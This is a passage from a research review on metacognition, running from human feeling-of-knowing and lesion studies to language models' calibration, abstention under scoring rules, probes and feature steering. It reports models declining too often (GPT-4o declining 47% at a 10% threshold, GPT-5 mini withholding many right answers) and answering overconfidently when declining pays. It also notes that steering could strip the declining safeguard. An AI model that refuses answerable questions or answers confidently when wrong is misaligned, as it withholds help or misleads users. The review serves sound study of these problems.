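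Two patients, R4 and R5, gave ratings that did not match how much they remembered, but they used those ratings normally to decide what to study longer. A third patient, L5, gave accurate ratings but spent more time on the pairs she had judged easier. Zortea and colleagues conclude that monitoring and control can fail independently.

R4 and R5 were poorly calibrated, since their ratings were wrong on average, but they were about as good as healthy people at telling which pairs they were more likely to remember. Their case is less striking than it sounds, because a person needs only that ranking to choose which pairs to study longest. Calibration would matter more if they had to decide whether to answer at all.

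Chance could also explain much of the pattern. The researchers compared each patient with the healthy group on about nine measures and counted a score as a deficit if it passed the usual 5% cut-off. With twenty patients, that makes 180 comparisons, so about nine deficits should appear even if the strokes had no effect. The study reports 13. As groups, the patients and healthy participants did not differ significantly on any measure of memory, monitoring or control. The paper also uses another patient, L3, as evidence, but its descriptions of that patient conflict.

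Skilled typists, whom Fleming and Dolan mention, provide better evidence that people can adjust their behaviour without being aware of an error. Typists make subtle adjustments after a real mistake even when they don't notice it. But when experimenters secretly insert errors on the screen, the typists accept the blame. Their adjustments seem to depend on what their fingers did, while their reports of errors seem to depend on what they saw.

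### Brain stimulation and brain structure

Researchers can also test whether a region contributes to monitoring by stimulating healthy brains, but the results conflict. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly suppress activity in the outer prefrontal cortex. According to Fleming and Dolan, this made people worse at judging their answers in a visual task but no worse at the task itself. Bor and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment in 2017 and did not find the effect.

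Imperio and Chua applied a weak electric current to the same general region while 36 people tried to recall which famous name they had learned with each proverb. Compared with sham stimulation, stimulating the left or right side changed neither their recognition nor the accuracy of their feelings of knowing. The statistical evidence for no effect was moderate. Earlier experiments with the same technique had improved feelings of knowing about general knowledge.

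This null result does not rule out a role for the region. The current may have been too weak or in the wrong place, and the earlier successes involved facts people already knew rather than pairs they had just learned. But the stimulation studies can't yet confirm what the injury studies suggest.

Brain scans give weaker evidence about causes. Filevich and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 children aged five and six who also did the partial ignorance task with toys in a box. The nine children who correctly admitted their ignorance both times had a thicker area of left orbitofrontal cortex, near the midline, than the other 15.

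This correlation comes from a very small sample and could reflect differences in general development, language or experience, so it does not show that thicker cortex helps a child to recognise ignorance. The orbitofrontal lesions in Kwok and colleagues' monkeys did not impair monitoring, but they did not extend as far towards the midline as the surgeons intended, so they may have missed the corresponding area.

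### Whether one process could produce both

Psychologists have built models in which a single process produces both an answer and a level of confidence, so even clear evidence that brain damage can impair monitoring alone would not prove that the brain has a separate system for monitoring.

In the simplest of these models, evidence for each option builds up until one option wins, and confidence is the strength of the evidence at that moment. Two people who are equally good at a task should then be equally good at judging their own answers. Fleming and Dolan reject this model, citing experiments that adjusted the difficulty of a visual task until everyone was right about 71% of the time. People still differed considerably in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

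Pleskac and Busemeyer proposed a less rigid version in which evidence keeps building up after the choice. Suppose someone picks the left-hand picture as the familiar one, then remembers a detail of the right-hand one. Her answer stays the same, but her confidence falls. An injury that disrupted only this later stage could make her confidence judgements less accurate without making her answers worse, even though the same process produced both.

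Del Cul and colleagues suggested that the brain uses two streams of evidence, one for the answer and one for what the person reports experiencing. This would explain why some patients with prefrontal damage were less likely to report seeing an image but identified it as accurately as other people. Maniscalco and Lau have explained the same findings differently. The findings show that brain damage can affect a person's judgement about an answer without making the answer less accurate, but they don't show how many processes are involved.

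### Familiar questions

Experiments with healthy people show that one clue they use to judge whether they know an answer is how familiar the question looks. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people arithmetic problems with two-digit numbers, such as 23 × 27, and repeated some of them until people learned the answers. Each time a problem appeared, people had to decide at once whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would need to work it out.

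*To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes the procedure in more detail. People had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it, which was meant to be too short for them to retrieve it first. Those who chose to retrieve had 1.4 seconds to start answering, and those who chose to calculate had 20 seconds. Correct answers from memory earned far more than correct calculated ones. People usually chose to retrieve when they knew the answer and to calculate when they didn't.

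Reder and Ritter varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the problems' parts. People's feeling of knowing depended more on how often they had seen the parts than on whether they knew the answer.

Suppose a woman has practised 23 + 27 many times and now sees 23 × 27. She has never learned that the answer is 621, but both numbers look familiar, so in less than a second she chooses to recall the answer rather than calculate it. She then has 1.4 seconds to respond, and she either says nothing or gets it wrong. In the experiment, people were just as likely to think they knew the answer after such a switch as they were with the original problem. Practice made their judgement worse, since a person who had never seen either number would have known to calculate. Language models may make a similar mistake, because they have internal features that respond to familiar names.

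She may instead have recalled the answer 50 from the original sum and mistaken it for the answer to the new problem. Schunn and colleagues tested this explanation with problems that people saw often but rarely answered. On five of every seven appearances, the screen went blank as soon as the person chose between retrieving and calculating, so people became familiar with the problem without much practice at the answer. Their decisions still depended on how familiar the problem was, not on whether they could retrieve any answer, right or wrong. The effect persisted when people had seen the problems 24 hours earlier.

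Work with word pairs also points to familiarity. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe had people learn pairs and later tested them with the first word as a cue. Rating the cue word for pleasantness beforehand raised people's feeling of knowing but did not improve their recall. Their recall improved when they had produced the second word themselves instead of reading it, but their feeling of knowing did not rise. The reverse should have happened if people were relying on Hart's monitor, which would respond to how well they had stored the answer.

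Schwartz and Metcalfe found an exception with general-knowledge questions, where earlier exposure to the answer could also raise the feeling of knowing.

### How much comes to mind

Koriat proposes that people judge whether they know an answer by trying to retrieve it and noticing how much comes to mind and how easily. They might recall a first letter, a related fact or a whole answer. They can't directly check whether any of it is right, so wrong information also strengthens the feeling of knowing.

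Such a crude method can work because most of what people remember is correct. Someone who claims to know whenever any answer comes to mind might do so on 60 of 100 questions. If 50 of those answers are right, the claim is correct 83% of the time. If the questions are misleading and only 10 are right, the same method is correct 17% of the time.

Koriat argues that Hart's procedure hides this, because it asks for a judgement only after the experimenter has decided that recall failed. When asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain, a person who says "Andorra" goes on to the next question. A person who says "Liechtenstein" has to say whether she would recognise the correct answer, which tells her that she was wrong. The experimenter counts both a wrong answer and a blank as failures, but a person who gives a wrong answer may feel that she has recalled the right one.

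Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, asked 36 students to answer 95 questions and, after each one, to estimate their chance of picking the right answer from four options. Many of the questions were deliberately misleading. For example, 14 students gave a name when asked who the first Roman emperor was, and none of them said Augustus.

Students gave an average estimate of 95% after a right answer, 84% after a wrong one and 59% when they had no answer. A wrong answer thus raised their confidence by 25 percentage points compared with having none.

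The table shows how well the estimates predicted the students' later choices, measured by gamma. It separates questions with mostly right answers from those with mostly wrong ones, and leaves six evenly divided questions out of both groups.

| Questions | Gamma, all responses | Gamma, only where the student gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 95 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 52 with mostly right answers | 0.69 | 0.50 |
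| 37 with mostly wrong answers | −0.05 | −0.05 |

On the misleading questions, the students' higher estimates averaged 94%, but they then picked the right answer only 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The same students were good judges of the other questions, so they had not simply been careless. The last column shows that the misleading questions also fooled students who had no answer to give. Koriat attributes this to parts of the wrong answer coming to mind.

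The familiarity account and Koriat's differ mainly in timing. Reder and her colleagues describe a quick judgement that comes before any search of memory and helps a person decide whether to search. In Koriat's view, the search begins as soon as the question appears, and the judgement depends on what it has turned up so far. A familiar question may also bring more to mind, so the two accounts are hard to separate outside carefully designed experiments. In both accounts, people make the judgement without consulting a record of what they know.

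On either account, a person can't improve her judgement just by attending more closely to the strength of the feeling, because a misleading question can produce as strong a feeling as an easy one. She needs other evidence about whether the answer is right.

The students were 11 percentage points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, which the mere presence of an answer can't explain. Koriat suggests that they relied on how easily an answer came to mind, since his earlier experiments had found that correct information comes to mind faster. The three-year-olds in Lyons and Ghetti's experiment seemed to use a similar clue.

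## Behavioural tests that let language models decline

A brain injury can make people's feelings of knowing less accurate without impairing their confidence in answers they have already given. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure of each kind of judgement in language models. Later researchers have used these measures to check whether models decline the right questions.

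### Judging an answer and predicting one

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues had a model write an answer, showed it the question and answer with two options, (A) true and (B) false, and measured the probability it gave to A. They tested four models from the AI company Anthropic, with between 800 million and 52 billion weights, on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, mathematics problems and computer programs.

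Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Without examples, though, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Giving the model 20 examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short. If five attempts to name a president produce four different names, most of the attempts must be wrong.

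One result suggested that language models may have trouble declining to answer. When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the largest model chose it too rarely, and its accuracy and calibration fell. Including examples in the prompt did not fix the problem.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, before it tries a question, of how likely it is to answer correctly. The training data came from asking a model each trivia question 30 times and recording how often it was right. An extra output added to the model was then trained to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. The table shows the AUROC of this estimate for the largest model.

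| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing words | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia helped with arithmetic but much less with the other tasks, and the estimates for new tasks were mostly too low.

P(IK) also depended on information in the text. The model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK). Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised P(IK), but by less, much as wrong information strengthens people's feeling of knowing.

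Most of these results come from models that had only been pretrained. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model with further training as an assistant looked badly calibrated, although a single rescaling of its probabilities largely fixed this. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found something similar in four families of open models. Training on preferred replies raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points on average but barely changed their accuracy or AUROC. The later training seems to have inflated the models' confidence without spoiling how well that confidence ranked their answers.

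P(True) therefore needs rescaling before it is compared with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, with partial credit for declining, Moon's models would have averaged 0.65 points if raw P(True) had been used to choose which questions to answer, less than the 0.75 they would have earned by declining every question.

### Knowledge of oneself or of hard questions

A model could predict its own successes by learning which questions are hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two 12-billion-weight models, A and B, that had the same design but different pretraining text. A's average estimate of the probability that it knew the answer, P(IK), was 46% on trivia questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. The estimates therefore depended partly on the particular model, but the difference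 was only about 6 points on average.

They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted B's successes with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.85 for A. Both models predicted A's successes with an AUROC of 0.86. A model with similar training could therefore predict another model's successes almost as well as that model could itself.

Evidence from other kinds of self-prediction is also mixed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models could not predict how they would respond to a hypothetical request. Binder and colleagues later found that fine-tuning could teach models to make such predictions.

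### Two games adapted from animal research

Language models are trained on a great deal of what people write about their own knowledge, so a model can sound uncertain by imitating it. Ackerman avoided this problem by adapting tests designed for animals.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to get the team as many right answers as possible. It first sees which of 50 earlier questions the teammate got right. Ackerman tested 17 models from six companies, all released between February 2024 and August 2025. The questions covered obscure facts and graduate-level science, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. An earlier test without a teammate showed which questions each model could answer.

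If a model monitors its own knowledge, it should delegate questions it got wrong in the earlier test more often than those it got right. A model could also do this by avoiding questions that look hard, so Ackerman controlled for topic, answer type, question length, the share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where a model's probabilities were available, the analysis also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

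Many models still delegated questions they had got wrong more often than those they had got right, and newer models tended to do so more than older ones. The effect was small, with a correlation of at most 0.3 between earlier success and the decision to answer, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Earlier success is a rough measure of knowledge, since a model can be right by luck. When Ackerman instead used how evenly a model had spread its probability over the options, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

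Surface features often predicted delegation at least as well, and sometimes misled the models. Several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some, most of all GPT-5, tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones.

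Hampton's worry about animals that decline by default also applies to language models. A model picks its next word from competing possibilities, so it may pick "delegate" only because no answer is strong enough. Ackerman tried a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, then saw the question again. The effect shrank but generally persisted.

In the Second Chance Game, a model is given a question from the earlier test, told that its previous answer was wrong without being shown that answer, and asked for a different one. This tests whether the model can work out what it would have answered and avoid it. Because models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, Ackerman compared the result with a version in which the model was told that its earlier answer had been "lost in transmission".

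Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the increase was at most half what it should have been. They could have achieved it by guessing, by picking an implausible option or by becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on either set of multiple-choice questions. These three tended to switch to the option that had been their second favourite. They were not the models that did best at delegating, so predicting an answer and judging one's chance of being right may be separate skills.

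### Telling a model what an error costs

A model that can judge its chance of being right should decline more often as the penalty for errors rises. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 multiple-choice questions with the scoring rule included. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so the best policy was to refuse every question. The models refused only 6–42% of the graduate-level science questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a bare gamble among four options, the same models refused 93–99% of the time.

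The models could therefore apply the scoring rule, but not while answering a difficult question. It helped to ask for the answer, the confidence and the decision in three separate requests. When the penalty for an error was eight points, this improved the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, though refusing everything would still have scored 0. Listing the same three steps in a single request did not consistently help. When the penalty was small, separate requests slightly lowered scores, because the models refused questions on which even a random guess was worthwhile.

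*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%. The models, mostly small or fast ones from 2025, answered almost every question at every penalty. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. Koriat and colleagues' schoolchildren responded more to a higher penalty, although they were playing for real prizes and their questions were much easier.

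Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often assess their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. GPT-5-nano is a good example. Its average stated confidence on the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam was 51%, so it should have declined nearly all of them when the penalty was 10 or more. When the researchers applied the threshold to its stated confidence themselves, its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost 0.

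The conclusion fits other models less well. The outside threshold improved the scores of all ten models on this exam, but every one still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only −0.46 because its monitoring had failed as well as its control. Its stated confidence averaged 85%, although it was usually wrong.

A reward for declining appears to have more effect than a penalty for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. They also asked for a confidence rating and added five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. When a model declined, they made it guess anyway to see whether it would have answered correctly. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on questions mostly about obscure facts.

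| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Researchers keep the most confident answers | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |

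Given the simple instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. The instruction was useless on Llama 3 8B, which answered only 0.2% of the questions. Adding the payoffs and principles produced a better balance, but for GPT-5 mini, ranking answers by stated confidence worked slightly better. Averaged over the three models tested, Zong and colleagues' method was better than the alternatives at withholding wrong answers while keeping right ones.

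That measure ignores the scoring rule the researchers had announced, under which answering scores better than declining, on average, only when the chance of being right is above 70%. With their method, GPT-5 mini was selective but still not cautious enough for that rule. It averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it could have earned by declining everything.

### Why declining often is not following the rule

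A model that declines more when a question states a scoring rule is not necessarily following the rule. Moon's experiment distinguishes following the rule from merely declining more. It used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The questions were short and factual, and used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule that gives credit of t for declining.

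In half the conditions, Moon added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions the models declined, with two larger models for comparison.

| Format | Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Without the line | Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
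| Without the line | Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| With the line | Average of the 12 checkpoints | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| With the line | Qwen3-14B | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| With the line | Phi-4 (14B) | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised the average from 20% to 91%. The models declined just as often with the line at t = 0.5, so the 91% figure alone does not show that they were responding to the strict threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires models to decline more often as the threshold rises.

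Individual questions provide a stricter check. Someone who declines a question at t = 0.5 puts their chance of being right below 50%, so they should also decline it at 0.9. Without the line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and OLMo 3's final version did so on 40%. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the stated threshold might have changed the model's estimate.

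The results with the line are harder to interpret, because a model could follow the rule and still decline nearly everything at every threshold if it gave itself less than a 50% chance on nearly every question. Its estimates would be far too low, and it would withhold many correct answers. Moon's rescaled P(True), used as an outside filter at t = 0.5, let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the line, the models answered only 7%.

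Other changes of wording also had a larger effect than the threshold. At t = 0.75, the models declined 55% of questions when Moon replaced the rule with permission to say "I don't know", and 9% when Moon kept the rule but asked for a reply of a few words.

Moon then removed the need for any self-assessment by showing the model its own answer, a stated probability that it was correct, and the threshold t. The model only had to decide whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, it should give the answer when t is 0.5 and withhold it when t is 0.9. The checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The average rose to 0.18 when there was no actual question, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' result for gambles.

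The test measures control imperfectly, because the choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on their own P(True) as on the probability they were given. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored much better, at 0.46 and 0.31. Yet the table shows that both models hardly adjusted to the threshold when they had to judge their own answers.

It is less clear whether the models at least declined the right questions. For every 100 questions they declined without the extra line, they gave up about seven more correct answers than if P(True) had been used to choose which questions to decline. But this figure varied widely between checkpoints and depended on how Moon graded the replies. Many abstentions did not open with a refusal, and a grader that looked for set phrases missed them.

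### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon next tried to teach the rule to OLMo 3 7B, using 2,276 trivia questions. In the training examples, the model answered only when its rescaled P(True) was above the stated threshold. Moon trained one version with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and another with 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each version answered, and the percentage answered when an outside filter applied the threshold to the untrained model's rescaled P(True).

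| Method | t = 0.3 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two thresholds | 17 | not tested | 31 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on four thresholds | 64 | 54 | 27 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Outside filter | 68 | 47 | 36 | 27 | 10 | 1 |

The first version answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although 0.3 is the more lenient threshold. It had learned what to do at two particular thresholds without learning how they relate. The second version answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose. It beat the always-abstain baseline at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training, but not at 0.75. The second version also had 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

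How often both versions answered depended heavily on the prompt's wording. At t = 0.75, putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made them answer about 93% of questions instead of 5% or fewer. Brown and colleagues found that children show a similar gap between practice and use.

Moon also tested whether the first version had learned about its own knowledge. A comparison model was trained the same way, except that another model's P(True) determined which questions it should answer. It chose questions just as well, so Moon concludes that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are generally difficult. In the same test on Qwen2.5-7B, training with the model's own P(True) worked slightly better, though this was a single training run. Qwen2.5-7B also beat the always-abstain baseline at the unseen threshold of 0.75, so the failure on OLMo 3 does not rule out training of this kind.

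Training OLMo 3 to state its confidence worked less well. In two of three runs, the model gave a confidence of 29% for almost every answer. The outside filter did better than any of the trained versions at 0.75, but it needs labelled examples that resemble the questions it will be used on. When Moon set the filter for all 12 checkpoints using general trivia and applied it to questions about more obscure facts, the filter let through too many answers and scored below the always-abstain baseline at 0.75.

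### Larger and newer models

The most detailed of these results come from small models, and larger ones seem to respond more to a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues' four frontier models mostly declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. They averaged between −0.05 and −0.31 at t = 0.75, and between −1.01 and −1.50 at t = 0.9. On a similar set of questions, the final versions of Moon's four small models averaged between −0.36 and −2.47 at t = 0.75, and none declined to answer detectably more often at t = 0.9.

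Size doesn't reliably predict performance, however. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 on Moon's main questions at t = 0.75, well above the always-abstain baseline, while the newer OLMo 3.1 32B scored −0.07. Large models can also err by declining too often. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. None of these experiments tested the most capable models released in the second half of 2026.

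## Experiments on confidence signals inside language models

When a model declines a question, its reply doesn't show whether it did so because it was uncertain of its answer. It may instead have learned to avoid questions that look hard, as Moon concluded about OLMo 3. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can investigate further by reading and changing the numbers it computes while producing a reply.

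### Probes and steering

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word fragment. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from this list. To build a probe for errors, researchers record the list h at one layer for many questions and label each question by whether the model answered it correctly. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and test the probe on new questions.

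If a probe can predict a model's errors from its internal activity, that activity contains information about the errors, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have learned from its training labels which kinds of questions the model gets wrong. For example, if a model is bad at chemistry, a probe can predict many of its errors by detecting that a question is about chemistry. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on other subjects, or by comparing it with a predictor that is given only the text of the question.

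Activation steering tests whether a signal inside a model affects its behaviour. Researchers replace an internal activation h with h + αd while the model runs, where d is the direction being tested and α sets the strength of the change. If the model then declines to answer more often, the direction can influence declining. But a large change may cause effects that never occur in ordinary use, so this result does not show that the direction normally influences whether the model declines.

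### Features that respond to known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity in the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers excluded the rest.

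The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. They looked for features that were active much more often on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to known names such as "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another responds to unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

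Steering with the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented details about a player who doesn't exist. When the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction, the model declined far fewer questions. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

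The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected the chat model, which had been further trained on when to decline. Ferrando and his colleagues infer that this later training used a signal that already existed. If so, a model may already have information about which names it recognises, and developers may only need to train it to use that information in its replies.

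The same features affect recall. Some parts of Gemma 2 2B normally extract facts about a name and pass them to the place where the answer will appear. Steering with the unknown-name feature made these parts attend less to the name, even for known names. Steering had a smaller effect on explicit self-reports. When a prompt asked whether the model was sure it knew a name, "yes" was the more likely answer even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly.

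### A familiar name without the fact

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its account of hallucination, as summarised in the online notes *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the model declines to answer by default, features for known names suppress that default, and hallucinations occur when the suppression happens by mistake. According to the notes, the researchers confirmed their findings by suppressing or adding features, but the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts.

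By this account, a model asked when an invented basketball player was born would keep its default and decline to answer, because no known-name feature would respond. If asked when LeBron James was born, it would recognise the name, which would switch off the default, and it would recall the date. If asked for the name of James's first piano teacher, it would again recognise James's name and the default would switch off, but it would have no fact to recall. Since it must still write something, it would produce a plausible name.

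The model correctly recognises the person but misjudges whether it can answer the question. Reder and Ritter's subjects made a similar mistake when they thought they knew the answer to an arithmetic problem because its numbers were familiar. To avoid this mistake, a model needs a signal of whether it knows the particular fact.

Ferrando and colleagues' known-name feature may not provide one, because they chose it by comparing names about which the model knew several facts with names about which it knew none. In a separate analysis, they looked for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones when a chat model does answer. The best feature in an earlier Gemma model, read before the answer began, had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to passages about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It is closer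 to what the piano-teacher question requires, though it would miss many errors.

### Whether models rely on these features

Ferrando and colleagues steered the model strongly, with a push about twice the size of its activity at that point. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and got the same strong effect. When they limited the feature to values it takes on ordinary questions, how often the model declined to answer barely changed.

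The main test used pairs of questions, such as one about a film the model knows and one about a film it doesn't. The researchers copied the value of either the known-name or the unknown-name feature from the unknown film's question into the known film's question, to see if the model would start declining to answer. They also copied values in the other direction, to see if it would stop. Copying either feature's value reproduced only a small fraction of the normal difference in declining between known and unknown names.

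This test can detect an effect when there is one. A direction linked to refusing instructions changed the model's behaviour at ordinary values, as did a set of 147 features that a small model uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects.

A single feature may capture only part of the information a model holds about a name, so Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference in activity between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-name value made the model decline to answer much more often, but removing it for questions about unknown names had little effect, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information and take over. In Gemma, removal had more effect than addition, which could happen if the model declines only when this signal is present together with others.

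Ferrando and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, since the model declined less once its altered weights could no longer write in the unknown-name direction. But that change affected every layer and every word, so it could have disturbed much more than the signal about a name. The best reading of both studies is that the feature detects unfamiliar names and can force a model to decline, but in ordinary declining it either plays a small part or shares that role with other parts of the model. Che and Li didn't test Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their results don't refute Anthropic's account of that model.

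Che and Li cite two other checks from 2026 that also give reasons for caution. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects invented names can differ from the one that makes a model decline to answer. Vicentino repeated the work on a Qwen model and found that steering one feature did not improve calibration, and that switching off several features increased hallucination.

Even a reliable familiarity signal would be a crude basis for declining to answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which examines a Polish model, warns that a filter based on familiarity declines more questions about obscure people and places. The model may know some of those answers. Steering could also stop a model from declining as easily as it made the model decline, so anyone able to alter the model's activity could remove the safeguard.

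### Knowledge that models hold but don't express

A model may sometimes answer wrongly even though it has stored the right answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared the knowledge models express in their outputs with what can be read from their internal activity. It measured knowledge by whether right answers ranked above wrong ones, since a single reply may be right or wrong by luck. The models consistently held more knowledge internally than they expressed, though the size of the gap varied. In extreme cases, a model internally ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts.

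Such cases limit what a model can learn by checking its own attempts. Several of the methods already described sample many answers and look for agreement, which can't help if none of the answers is right. The attempts may even all give the same wrong answer.

Because researchers train the internal scorer on labelled answers, it may learn to pick out right answers that the model does not know. If the questions ask whom various people married, for example, the scorer could learn that the right answer is usually someone of the same nationality and period. It would then rank right answers highly even if the model had not stored the marriages. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) also reports that models' activity contains information about their errors, most of it at the words that give the answer. But the probes trained to detect this information often failed on kinds of task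 that were absent from their training, which suggests that they had not found a general signal of truth.

*MoRFI* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence, because the model itself has to produce the missing fact. Fine-tuning models on facts that were new to them damaged their recall of older knowledge. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.19 after this training, compared with 0.36 after training on facts it already knew. Steering single features restored some of the lost answers, and the better-performing version knew 72–87% of the recovered facts. At least some of the apparent ignorance was therefore a failure to retrieve facts still stored in the weights.

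A signal that an answer is wrong would help a model decide when to abstain, even if it could not find the right answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Cacioli in which probes separated right answers from wrong ones modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while the models' stated confidence on the same questions was close to chance.

### From confidence to declining

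Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment to test whether models act on such a signal. They turned questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones of varying plausibility. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each had to reply with a single number, without reasoning first.

Phase 1 measured GPT-4o's confidence before it had the option of declining to answer. The model got 63.7% of the 1,000 test questions right. The researchers took the probability it gave to its chosen option and rescaled it using a separate set of 1,000 calibration questions. The rescaled probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 on the test questions, though the paper also reports 0.90 on the calibration questions.

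Phase 2 added a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence from Phase 1 predicted which questions it would decline much better than their difficulty, their content or how easily a search found relevant text. Raising confidence by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points.

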